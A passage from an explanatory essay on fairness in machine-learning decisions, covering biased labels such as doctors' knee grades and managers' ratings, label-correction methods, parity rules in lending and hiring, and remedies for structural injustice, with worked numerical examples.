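Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee. The choice of measure could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with both severe pain and severe damage, keeping the total number of knees classed as severely damaged the same under both measures. Under the network's measure, 22 per cent of black patients' knees qualified, compared with 11 per cent under the doctors' grade. However, nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from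 surgery. The network's measure also accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain among individuals, compared with 10 per cent for the grade.

Pain is also an imperfect label for damage, because stress affects it. The design partly deals with this by giving the network only an X-ray, which does not show stress. But Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks that could apparently predict from a knee X-ray whether someone avoided beer or refried beans. For beer, the network ranked an abstainer above a drinker 73 per cent of the time. A knee does not show whether someone avoids beer, so the network must have relied on patterns that happen to correlate with avoiding it. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, used the same collection of X-rays as the pain study and found that a network could identify with over 95 per cent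 accuracy which clinic had taken an image. If clinics differ in their patients' race and pain, a network could predict pain by recognising the clinic.

The pain study included checks for such shortcuts. Its network still predicted pain almost as strongly among patients of the same race, income and education. When the team trained it on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31 per cent of the racial gap on average, against 7 per cent for the doctors' grade. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed to the original 43 per cent, although training on fewer clinics also means using less data. The network's advantage over the doctors' grade is too large to come from recognising the clinic alone, but the team could not identify which features of the knee the network uses.

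An employer could replace managers' ratings with sales figures or the results of a work test, but it would have to check that the new label is less skewed than the old one. Sales figures would not help much if the same prejudiced managers decide who gets the best customers.

### Checking a small sample

A better label may be too expensive to collect for everyone. The employer cannot put 2,000 workers through a fair trial, but it might manage 200. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a subset of people even if the subset is too small to train a model, because developers can still use it to compare models.

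The employer could also use the sample to recalibrate the scores without knowing why the managers erred. It would draw workers at random from each group, including those with poor ratings, and sort them into bands by score. If 80 per cent of the workers from B who score around 48 per cent pass the trial, the employer would treat a score of 48 per cent as 80 per cent for future applicants from B.

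The sample has to be fairly large, though. Estimating a pass rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 60 to 100 people if the rate is between 50 and 80 per cent. The employer would therefore need 600 to 1,000 trials to cover five bands in each of two groups. It could use fewer if it assumed that the managers' error rate was the same throughout group B, but that assumption would have to be correct.

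Recalibration also usually leaves the people within each group in the same order. In the hospital, it could raise black patients' scores to match their illness on average, but a black patient who lives far from any clinic would still score lower than an equally sick black patient who lives next door to one. Developers have to change the label or the inputs to correct that.

### Why more of the same data can make matters worse

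Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias, although it is cheaper than running trials. In world M, managers rate 30 per cent of group B as good, although 50 per cent are. If the employer had only ten records from group B, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least five had good ratings, and its estimate would then match or exceed the true figure by luck. With 10,000 records, its estimate would almost certainly be within a percentage point or so of 30 per cent. More records reduce only the random error, so the model's estimate settles near the managers' average rating.

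*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* tests this with active learning, in which a program chooses which cases people should label next. One experiment used American census records in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers treated income as a biased label for what people's skills deserved. They invented a true outcome by switching randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until the shares for men and women matched. The program began with ten labelled people and added others one at a time, up to 200, favouring those predicted to reduce the gap between the sexes.

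The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by recorded income, but less accurate for women when judged by the invented outcome. As the data grew, the first difference shrank and the second widened. The reversal makes sense because a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for nine in ten women according to the records, but for only two in three according to the invented outcome.

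Some data-collection methods find the group that the model currently serves worse and gather more cases from it. Here they would have classified men as the disadvantaged group.

A second experiment used real annotators, who had judged whether 1,471 Twitter posts were offensive. About ten people had labelled each post, and the researchers kept the label from the one most biased against African American English. They added ten posts at a time for 60 rounds. The gap in accuracy between dialects closed almost completely when measured against the biased labels, but it grew when measured against labels from annotators told to consider context.

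The researchers chose the annotators to create a worst case, and the true outcome in the census experiment depends on their assumption that men and women were equally deserving. The experiments therefore show that more data can do harm, but not how often it does.

More data from a disadvantaged group can help a great deal once the label is sound. In the knee study, networks trained on a diverse set of patients explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the doctors' grade. A network trained on an equally large set without black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

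### Leaving out inputs that predict the error

Developers who cannot replace a biased label can still choose the model's inputs. An input can be harmful if it helps the model predict the label's errors, as distance from a clinic does when the label is medical cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when it is better to omit such an input.

In the main example, two people each had three arrests last year, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose the average person commits ten offences a year in both areas, and police detect three in ten offences in the heavily policed area and one in ten in the other. In the heavily policed area three arrests are average, so the first person probably commits about ten offences a year. In the lightly policed area the average is one arrest, so the second person is probably well above average and may commit,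 say, 17 offences. If both continue as before, the first person can expect three arrests next year and the second 1.7. Adding the area to a model would correctly raise the first person's predicted arrests, but that person is the less likely of the two to offend.

The general result compares a simple model, which predicts the label *Y′* from the features *X*, with a complex one that also uses *Z*. Let *D* be the amount by which adding *Z* changes a person's prediction. If each model predicts the average label exactly for people with the same inputs, the theorem comes down to this:

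(complex model's mean squared error) − (simple model's mean squared error) = E[*D*²] − 2E[*DY*]

Both errors are measured against the true outcome *Y*. The term E[*D*²] is the error added by changing the predictions, and it is never negative. The term 2E[*DY*] is the benefit, which is positive only if the predictions tend to rise for people who have the outcome. If *Z* is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same *X*, the benefit is zero and including *Z* makes the model worse. If *Z* raises the predictions of people who are less likely to have the outcome, the benefit is negative and the model gets even worse.

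When the complex model is linear in *Z*, this gives the earlier rule against features whose correlations with the label and the outcome have opposite signs. Opposite signs guarantee harm, but a feature with a weak correlation in the right direction can also do harm, because it improves the model only if E[*DY*] is more than half of E[*D*²].

Developers can calculate the correlation with the label from their records. Nobody has recorded the outcome, so they have to estimate the correlation with it from a small sample of true outcomes or make an assumption about it. This still requires less information than knowing the label's error rates, because in a clear case the direction of the correlation is enough.

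To see how much the assumption matters, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests made in one large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained a simple model to predict rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a complex one that also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. In the simulation, the chance of reoffending rose with past arrests and fell with age, and the researchers could vary how much it depended on the district.

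The simple model predicted the simulated offences better whenever people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same record. The complex model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend, as they might be if police concentrate on those districts because more crime happens there. A developer's decision to include location therefore depends on which assumption holds in the county, which the simulation cannot determine.

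The medical test had data on the outcome as well as the label. It used the records released with the hospital study, which are synthetic but imitate the real ones. The researchers trained both models to predict future cost. The complex model used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the simple one used only the 128 inputs that describe the patient's current health. They then counted how many of the patients with the highest scores had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

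The 128-input model found more of these high-need patients than the 150-input model, however many places the programme had. It also selected more black patients. Both models had the same biased label, so the improvement came entirely from removing inputs. The researchers removed 22 inputs together, so it is unclear which ones had made selection worse, but past cost is a plausible candidate because it reflects the same barriers to care as future cost.

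### Working backwards from the error rate

If the employer knows how often the managers are wrong, it can undo their errors on average. As before, let *p* be the share of a group who are good workers and *m* the share of those whom managers mark down. If managers never give an undeserved good rating, the share rated good is *r* = *p*(1 − *m*), so *p* = *r*/(1 − *m*). In world M, this gives 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5 for group B, which is the true share. The same division corrects the score of 48 per cent to 80 per cent.

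The answer depends heavily on *m*, as the table shows for a group in which managers rate 30 per cent of workers good.

| Assumed share of good workers marked down | Implied share of good workers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% |

An assumed *m* above 70 per cent is impossible, because it would imply that more than 100 per cent of the group are good workers. The ratings are consistent with any lower value. An error in *m* also has a larger effect towards the bottom of the table. Overestimating *m* by 10 points adds 10 points to the estimated share of good workers if the true *m* is 40 per cent, and 25 points if it is 60. A trial of 184 good workers from group B would estimate *m* to within 10 points, which would put the share of good workers in the group between 43 and 60 per cent.

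Undeserved good ratings change the calculation. If *f* is the share of unsuitable workers whom managers rate good, then *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). With *m* still at 40 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, the share of good workers in group B would be 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. An employer that ignored *f* would overestimate it at 50 per cent.

A developer can make the same correction during training by changing how much each record counts. In world M, each worker from B whom the managers rated good would count as 1⅔ good workers and *minus* ⅔ of an unsuitable one. These weights make no sense for any single worker, but they correct the totals, raising the number of good workers from 300 to 500 and lowering the number of unsuitable ones from 700 to 500. Wang, Liu and Levy proposed corrections of this kind in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2021), for labels whose error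 rates differ between groups.

These corrections assume that the errors depend only on a worker's group and true ability. Suppose half the workers in B have degrees, and half the graduates and half the non-graduates are good. The managers mark down 20 per cent of the good graduates and 60 per cent of the good non-graduates. The average is still 40 per cent, so the corrected total for the group is right. But the managers rate 40 per cent of all graduates and 20 per cent of all non-graduates as good, and dividing by 0.6 gives 67 and 33 per cent. The true figure is 50 per cent for both, so the correction overrates graduates and underrates non-graduates, whom the managers treated worst.

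One response is to learn the pattern of errors from examples. *GFLC* (2025) describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) that uses an "alignment set", a small sample for which developers have both the recorded and the true label. The method learns from this set which kinds of people tend to have wrong labels, then trains on all the data, weighting the records accordingly. An employer could use its trial results as the alignment set. This would handle the graduates correctly if the sample contained enough people with and without degrees.

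Sometimes the label differs from the outcome for reasons that have little to do with recording errors. For example, a hospital that treats its sickest patients successfully will record few deaths among them, so a model trained on deaths may rate them as low-risk. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* credits Guerdan and colleagues (2023) with a causal framework that separates five sources of bias in labels. Separating these sources helps a developer decide what to correct before choosing an error rate.

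### Finding the wrong labels

A different approach looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. Li and colleagues developed a method called decoupled confident learning, which works in three steps:

1. Train a separate model for each group and use it to score people whose records it has not seen.
2. Within each group, calculate the average score of people with the favourable label and the average score of those without it.
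3. Delete the records of people without the favourable label who score at least as high as the average person with it. Also delete those of people with the label who score no higher than the average person without it.

Suppose that in world M every good worker in group B has a certificate and nobody else does. Managers rated 300 of the 500 holders good, so the model gives each holder a score of 60 per cent and everyone else zero. The average score is 60 per cent among workers with good ratings and about 17 per cent among the rest. The method therefore deletes the 200 certificate holders with poor ratings, who are exactly the workers the managers misjudged.

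But, as with the certificate discussed earlier, if some colleges taught the course badly, honest managers would give the same ratings, and the method would delete 200 accurate ones. The method treats surprising labels as wrong, which is reasonable only if the developer already has reason to believe that the labels are biased and the features are reliable.

Deleting wrong labels instead of correcting them also leaves group B's share of good workers too low. After the deletion, the group has 300 good workers among 800, or 37.5 per cent, which is closer than 30 per cent to the true share of 50 per cent. The remaining gap would matter most where the features are less informative than this certificate, because the model then relies more on the group's average.

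In the simulation with 10,000 people described earlier, Li and colleagues' method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, which uses one model for everyone. The ordinary version made things worse for the minority because it deleted so many correct favourable labels that the remaining data understated the group's qualifications more than random deletion would have.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on social media posts that might be hateful towards young adults or older people. They treated the answer to a single question, whether a post was hate speech, as the biased label, and a more careful measure that combined eight aspects of each post as the truth. Their method found considerably more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, and a similar share of its deletions were correct. They acknowledge that it does not deal with errors that depend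 on features other than group and true outcome, so it could work poorly in the case of the managers who favour graduates.

### Writing down how the labels went wrong

*ProbLog4Fairness*, by Adriaensen and colleagues, lets a developer describe measurement errors in a programming language for rules that hold with some probability. A program might state that lenders give loans to people who can repay them but wrongly refuse 10 per cent of reliable applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

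In training, a neural network first predicts the true outcome, such as whether someone can repay. A program that describes the errors in the records then converts this prediction into the probability of each recorded label. The computer adjusts the network so that these probabilities better fit the actual records. After training, the developer removes the program and uses the network's predictions of the true outcome. If the program describes the errors correctly, the network can fit the records without learning the errors.

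In tests on 10,000 artificial records, this method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true labels. Adriaensen and colleagues also tried giving it the wrong error rate. The model was most accurate when given the real rate, 30 per cent, but small mistakes in the rate did little harm. A wrong error rate shifts everybody's score, but it changes a yes-or-no decision only for people near the threshold. It is therefore likely to matter more to an employer that needs accurate probabilities than to one that only needs a shortlist.

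The main improvement over earlier methods is that the program can describe several kinds of error at once. Adriaensen and colleagues used celebrity photographs that annotators had labeled inconsistently for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. The mistakes were related to smiling, blurry pictures and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three gave much better results than correcting for any one alone.

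However, a more detailed program is not always better. In the test on students' exam results, which people had predicted with a bias against men, a program that ignored undeserved favourable predictions did better than the full version. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the full version had too little data, since only 149 of the 856 students had failed. In both tests, they estimated the error rates from true labels that most developers would not have, so the results show what the method can do with good information.

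Other recent methods change suspicious labels instead of deleting records. Fair-OBNC (2024) changes them so that the share of favourable labels becomes more equal between groups. *GFLC* extends this work by using a graph, a network of linked records, to correct labels whose errors depend on the group. Changing labels avoids the shortfall that deletion causes, but aiming for equal shares brings back the assumption that the groups are equal.

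## What can be done when the data are right and the conditions behind them are unjust?

In world I, the managers' ratings are correct, and group B has 300 good workers instead of 500 only because it lacked training. None of the corrections for measurement bias would change that number, because a better label would pick out the same 300 people and more trials would confirm the figure.

Helping the 200 people who missed out requires changing who gets selected, which facts the employer may use, what happens to people with low scores, or the conditions that produced the scores. Each option places a burden on different people.

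### Selecting more people from the disadvantaged group

The simplest change is a lower cut-off for group B. In the two-score example, the employer hired 300 people from A and 100 from B. If it keeps the 400 jobs but wants demographic parity, it has to hire 200 people from each group. Only 100 people in B score 0.8, so the other 100 have to come from those who score 0.2, and 80 of them will be unable to do the job. The number of good workers falls from 320 to 260.

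This harms both the employer and the 100 applicants from A who lose their places, 80 of whom would have done the job well. It may also harm the 80 new workers from B who cannot do the job, if the employer soon dismisses them. The employer could avoid much of the damage by training them instead, but would have to pay for the training.

The employer would have lost far fewer good workers, only 10, if the extra 100 applicants from B had scored 0.7. This is why a preference that applies only near the cut-off is attractive. Hellman thinks her principle explains the common intuition that employers and universities should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups. Such a preference has little effect on the overall quality of those selected because it changes few decisions. In the two-score example it would change none, since nobody in B is just below the cut-off.

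### When unjust causes justify equal selection rates

An employer that accepts these drawbacks needs a reason to aim for equal rates in particular. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) develops the obvious argument, that the groups would have been equal if society had treated them justly, but rejects it as a general rule.

Hertweck and colleagues start from the assumption that "we're all equal", which Friedler and colleagues had applied to both people's abilities and their innate potential. Hertweck and colleagues separate the two, and use "life's bias" for the influences that turn equal potential into unequal abilities. In an example they take from Reuben Binns, women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, which would be measurement bias. Women are also more likely to be single parents, which would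 be life's bias because it makes repayment harder.

People are responsible for neither measurement bias nor life's bias, so it seems that a decision should correct for both. This suggests that selection rates should be equal if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has driven them apart. People can disagree about which cases of life's bias are unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice to other children, even if the stories raise test scores and are more common in some cultures than in others.

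The first counterexample involves a severe disorder that begins before birth. Only pollution makes the risk higher for some fetuses than for others, and discrimination has forced mothers in the "green" group to live near chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. Doctors have a test that predicts the disorder perfectly, and it selects a larger share of green patients than of others. All the conditions for equal rates hold, yet equal rates would mean treating some fetuses that would not develop the disorder or failing to treat some that would. Either mistake harms someone and helps nobody, so no patient could reasonably ask for it.

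In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. They save far more lives in the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. An algorithm that maximised the number of rescues might give members of the orange group ten times the green group's chance of survival. Nobody wronged the green group, whose members prefer to live near one another. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness requires making the chances somewhat more equal, even if fewer people are saved. They admit this example is less robust than the first, and a reader who would always save the larger number will reject it.

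One could object that the first case is unlike most decisions, because healthy patients do not want the treatment, whereas nearly every applicant wants the job or the loan. Hertweck and colleagues reply that selection can harm people in ordinary cases too, since a student may fail at a university that is too demanding. The argument for equal rates then depends partly on how selection affects the people selected, which researchers can model.

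### How lending more can lower a group's credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents an early and influential model of this kind for lending. A bank sees each applicant's credit score and knows how likely people with that score are to repay. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, and one who defaults loses 150. Applicants the bank refuses keep the same score. The model calculates how the disadvantaged group's average score changes after one round of loans.

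For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money only when *p* is above 80 per cent. Borrowers with chances between 67 and 80 per cent would therefore gain on average from loans that a profit-maximising bank refuses, and a rule that makes the bank lend to them does some good. Below 67 per cent, both the bank and the borrower lose on average.

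Suppose a group of 1,000 people has 300 members with a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 200 with a 70 per cent chance and 500 with a 40 per cent chance. If they borrow, their credit scores are expected to change by +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points respectively. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of the group with loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
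| 30% (the bank's own choice) | +15.75 |
| 50% | +17.25 |
| 65% | +8.25 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

The group's average score rises most when the bank lends to half its members. If the bank lends to 65 per cent, the average still rises, but less than if the bank had maximised its profit. At 80 per cent, the average falls.

Demographic parity can lead a bank to lend so freely to a disadvantaged group that the group's average credit score falls. If the group is small, the bank loses less by lending too freely to it than by turning away profitable customers in the majority, so it sets the common lending rate close to the one that suits the majority. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a simulated population that was 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. Demographic parity lowered the black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its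 profit on a good loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit. At the higher cost, the bank lent less to everyone, so parity required fewer risky loans.

Liu and colleagues also tested equality of opportunity, which requires that, among people who would repay, the bank lend to the same share in each group. In these simulations it never lowered the black group's average score. But it is not always the safer rule, because they prove that it can harm a group in other circumstances. It can even make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without the rule, if that group is very unequal internally.

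The model simplifies by treating the credit score as the measure of well-being, which leaves out whatever the borrower did with the money. It also assumes that refusing a loan does no harm, although the harm of wrongly refusing people does appear as a growing gap between the groups. The finding applies most clearly where the scores are right. If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, it lends the group too little, and a parity rule has more room to help before it does damage. In the 2003 data, black and white borrowers with the same score repaid at different rates, which Liu and colleagues say could be a sign of mismeasured scores.

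Under their alternative, the bank would choose the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would lend to the 200 people with a 70 per cent chance of repaying, but to no one with a lower chance. If a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4, the bank's profit from the group would fall from $150 to $50, and the group's average score would rise by another 1.5 points. The bank would give up a lot of profit for a small gain, but at least the trade-off would be visible to everyone. Unlike a parity rule, this method requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

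### What happens after the first round

Studying a single round of decisions may miss benefits that take time to appear. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending until the groups settled into a stable state. Demographic parity first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Equality of opportunity also improved both. According to the paper, the best policy depends on the task and on where the groups start, so these findings do not refute Liu and colleagues' result.

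In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine whether a fairer policy can also end up better for the lender. They consider a lender that uses data from before it makes any loans to choose how much weight to give fairness. They then apply the chosen policy again to the people whose scores those loans have changed.

Their main result concerns applicants at the lender's break-even point, where the expected profit is zero. If such an applicant repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time. So as long as repayment raises scores, a lender that counts only its profits and losses on loans can reduce its later losses by lending slightly below the break-even point. Giving fairness little or no weight then hurts one side without helping the other.

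This holds if fairness means lowering the refusal rate of the group the lender refuses most often, since nobody else has to lose a loan. Demographic parity is harder to defend this way because the lender can also close the gap by refusing more people in the advantaged group. In a simulation with 500,000 applicants based on American credit data, parity raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 at some weights. Because white applicants were the majority, the business lost from them outweighed the gains from black applicants. The lender's later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

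Without the parity requirement, the room for improvement depended on how much repaying a loan raised a borrower's score. When repayment added 37.5 points, it was beneficial to lower the cut-off for black applicants from about 655 to at least 620. When repayment added 150 points, that figure fell to 550. The cut-off for white applicants did not change in either case.

However, these figures compare losses only in the second round, and the riskier loans in the first round also cost money. That cost is close to zero for a small change in the cut-off, but it may not be for a drop of 100 points. The study also counts every loan as a benefit to the borrower, even one that ends in default.

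A lender that looks only at the accuracy of its decisions can mistake a harmful policy for a success. In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues judged a lender by its accuracy and assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more black applicants then improved the lender's later accuracy. Defaults lowered some borrowers' scores so much that the lender was now right to refuse them, when refusing them would otherwise have been a mistake.

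### The case against parity rules

Moritz Hardt, who later worked on the lending study with Liu, had already argued in *approaching fairness* (2016) that demographic parity does not guarantee fairness and that a poor rule could do more harm than no rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest version of this case. It examines definitions of fairness that limit disparities between groups and definitions that limit the influence of traits such as race, and argues that both kinds typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal the decision-maker has. In university admissions, for example, following these definitions can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one the university could have chosen by pursuing those two aims directly.

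Part of the trouble with error rates, as Sam Corbett-Davies explained in an interview with Gradient Flow, is that very low-risk or very high-risk people, whose cases are easy, can change them without changing what the fair decision should be. Suppose a court jails 120 of the 400 defendants in group B who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 30 per cent, while the rate in group A is 15 per cent. If police arrested another 400 harmless people from group B and the court released them all, B's rate would fall to 15 per cent, equal to A's. The court would still have jailed the same 120 people, and 400 others would have been arrested needlessly.

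The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that equalising error rates in criminal justice may increase the burden on black communities. If 500 black defendants and 300 white defendants would go on to be rearrested, an algorithm that misses half of each group misses 250 black defendants and 150 white ones. Where crime mostly harms people who live nearby, the additional missed cases could harm black communities more than fewer wrongful detentions would help them. She also cites an analysis of the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, which estimated that equalising false positive rates without detaining more people would have raised violent crime by 7 per cent.

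Whether this happens depends on the base rates and the size of each group, and Mayson does not say that it always will. Her deeper objection is that the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently. It might have to classify white defendants as high-risk above a 15 per cent chance of rearrest and black defendants only above 25 per cent, so that a person with a 20 per cent chance would be classified as high-risk if white but not if black. Equalising error rates means comparing people who turn out to behave in the same way, but when the court decides, it cannot know how they will behave.

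Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare parity rules with a policy that a university has designed to achieve its aims. But a university that would otherwise do nothing for disadvantaged applicants might still improve matters by adopting a parity rule, and outsiders can check compliance far more easily than they can check whether the university pursued diversity sincerely. Some of the apparent loss may also shrink over time, as in the lending model where slightly riskier loans produced better customers. And some people will accept a worse total for a fairer distribution, as Hertweck and colleagues do in the flood example.

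These replies show that parity does not inevitably harm the groups it is meant to help, but not that it generally benefits them. The critics' case is strongest where the records are accurate and selection can hurt people who are not ready for it, as a loan can hurt a borrower who is unable to repay it, and weaker where selection does little harm to those who fail.

### Forbidding the use of accurate information

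Another option is to keep the selection rule but exclude a fact from its inputs. If Hellman's insurer ignored Amy's history of abuse, it would have to recover the cost from someone else, and Hellman suggests charging all customers a little more.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, including 20 victims of abuse. The expected yearly cost of a policy is $300 for each victim and $100 for everyone else. A single price of $104 would cover the total. But a competitor that asks about abuse can offer the other 980 customers a price of $100, and many of them will leave. Victims then make up a growing share of the first insurer's customers, so it has to raise its price towards $300. By then it will have lost most of its business, and its attempt to help Amy will have failed.

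A law that binds all insurers prevents this, because no competitor can offer the lower price. Hellman notes that many American states have adopted such laws for victims of abuse. The other customers each pay $4 more, which few of them will notice. The increase would be more noticeable if the group were larger. With 400 high-risk customers in every 1,000, the single price would be $180, and some low-risk people might decide to go without life insurance, which would push the price up further.

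This remedy works well for Amy because insurers can spread the cost of her risk across many people. It is less suitable for hiring. If a law banned the test, the employer in the two-score example could do no better than choose 400 of the 1,200 applicants at random, and would expect to get 160 good workers instead of 320. The employer would also have a reason to look for other signs of skill, including signs of group membership, since group A has more good workers. The 80 good workers in group B who had got jobs through their scores could lose the most, because the test was how they showed their skill.

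### Offering help instead of punishment

A prediction does harm only through how people use it. Mayson argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible. Given the same forecast that a defendant will miss a hearing, a court could jail him until the trial, or it could send him reminders and pay for his travel. If unjust conditions have raised the risk in one group, the system's response to risk determines whether more of that group's members go to jail or more of them get help.

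The employer in world I could similarly offer training to everyone in the low pool. With the sharper test described earlier, that pool contains 500 people from group A and 750 from group B, so 60 per cent of the places would go to group B without any rule that mentioned the group. There would be no reason to equalise the rates at which the two groups were offered training, just as there was no reason to equalise treatment for the disorder in Hertweck and colleagues' example.

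Support costs money, and in the courts the public would pay for most of it. It also requires knowing whose behaviour a programme would change, which a risk score does not show. The score estimates how likely something is to happen if nobody intervenes. Some people at very high risk may gain nothing from a programme, while others at moderate risk would gain a great deal. An agency that spends its whole budget on the people with the highest scores may therefore help fewer people than it could. And if defendants face jail for refusing help, that help is still partly a form of restraint.

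Mayson's proposal keeps detention for people who are truly dangerous but limits what can justify it. She argues that courts should say more clearly which risks matter, and that a risk they cannot measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. Poor accuracy can also be a problem, and she praises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for concluding in 2018 that it could not predict violence well enough to give judges scores for it.

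### Changing the conditions

Hiring rules, pricing laws and court programmes all deal with people after injustice has harmed them. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, objects that a fairness metric may distribute one resource well at one moment, but only among people who were able to apply for it. Those who never gained the confidence, money or schooling to apply are not in the data.

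Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose that researchers measure the conditions themselves, using social determinants. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution, shared by the people in it, that varies largely because of social forces such as public spending. School funding per pupil is an example. An applicant's race is not, because it describes an individual, and neither is a postcode, because it is only an administrative label. They point out that a government can improve the schools in a postcode but not the postcode itself.

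They argue that remedies based only on race or similar traits can create new structural injustice of this kind. Their model of university admissions has a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and applicants' preparation depends only on their region. The figures below are invented to fit those assumptions. The university has 800 places. It first admits everyone with a high score, then changes the cut-offs to admit 40 per cent of minority applicants and 40 per cent of the others.

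| Applicants | Number | Admitted on scores alone | Admitted at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, rich region | 200 | 120 (60%) | 140 (70%) |
| Minority, poor region | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
| Others, rich region | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 525 (53%) |
| Others, poor region | 400 | 40 (10%) | 35 (9%) |

The change helps many people who went to bad schools. But it also helps minority applicants from the rich region, who already had a 60 per cent chance. And it takes places from non-minority applicants in the poor region, who went to the same bad schools as the minority applicants there. A preference based on school funding would treat both groups in the poor region alike. It would do less for minority applicants in the rich region, which is a flaw if they face discrimination that the model leaves out.

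Tang and colleagues want this kind of audit to come before any remedy. One obstacle is that standard research datasets often omit addresses, so researchers cannot link people to nearby schools or clinics. Even after an audit, someone has to fund better schools, usually a government rather than the employer or university that uses the algorithm. School improvements will also come too late for today's applicants, who may need preference in selection or a training place.

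Even fully correcting the unjust conditions would leave some good workers without jobs if the number of jobs stayed the same. Suppose the employer in world I has 800 jobs and can identify every good worker. At first it hires all 500 good workers from group A and all 300 from group B. If someone then trains group B properly, there are 1,000 good workers for the 800 jobs, and a fair choice among them would take about 400 from each group. That would leave 200 good workers without a job, about 100 from each group. Employing them too would take more jobs, just as giving more sick patients a dedicated nurse takes more nurses.

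## What happens when the remedy does not fit the source?

An employer that cannot tell whether it is in world M or world I may choose a remedy that suits the wrong one. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for 800 places, and the managers rate them as they rated the past workers. They rate 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B as good, and these ratings are the only information the employer has.

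### Filling 800 places

If the employer hires everyone rated good, it gets 800 good workers in either world. In world I, those are all the good workers. In world M, it has turned away 200 equally good people from group B. The employer will never see this in its own results, because everyone it hired does well.

Suppose the employer hires 400 people from each group instead. From group A it hires 400 of the 500 rated good. From group B it hires the 300 rated good and another 100 at random from the 700 rated poor. In world M, 200 of those 700 are good, so about 29 of the 100 extra hires can do the job, and the total number of hires who can do the job is about 729. In world I, none of the extra hires can do the job, so the total is 700.

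Hiring equal numbers from each group is therefore a weak remedy even in world M, where the groups are equally able. The employer still does not know which people the managers misjudged, and about 171 of the 200 still have no job. With correct ratings, the employer could hire 400 of the 500 good candidates in each group.

Now suppose the employer assumes it is in world M and changes 200 of group B's poor ratings to good ones. It then picks 400 people at random from the 500 in each group who now have good ratings. If it is in world M and finds the right 200 people, all 800 hires are good. In world I, those 200 poor ratings were correct, so only 300 of the 500 B candidates now rated good can do the job, and the 400 hires from B include about 240 good ones. The correction leaves the employer with about 160 fewer good workers, and about 60 good workers from group B lose their places to people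 who cannot do the work.

| Method | Good hires in world M | Good hires in world I |
|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone rated good | 800 | 800 |
| Hire 400 from each group, best-rated first | 729 | 700 |
| Change 200 of B's ratings, then hire 400 from each group | 800 | 640 |

The total of 800 in the last row depends on the employer finding the good people among those in B with poor ratings. If the employer in world M chose the 200 at random from everyone in B with a poor rating, only about 57 of them would be good, and the total would be 686. That is worse than leaving the ratings alone and hiring equal numbers.

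The opposite mistake is to treat world M as world I. An employer that offered training to everyone in group B with a poor rating would train 200 people for a job they can already do. If the same managers rated them afterwards, many would get a poor rating again.

### Fairness rules applied to biased labels

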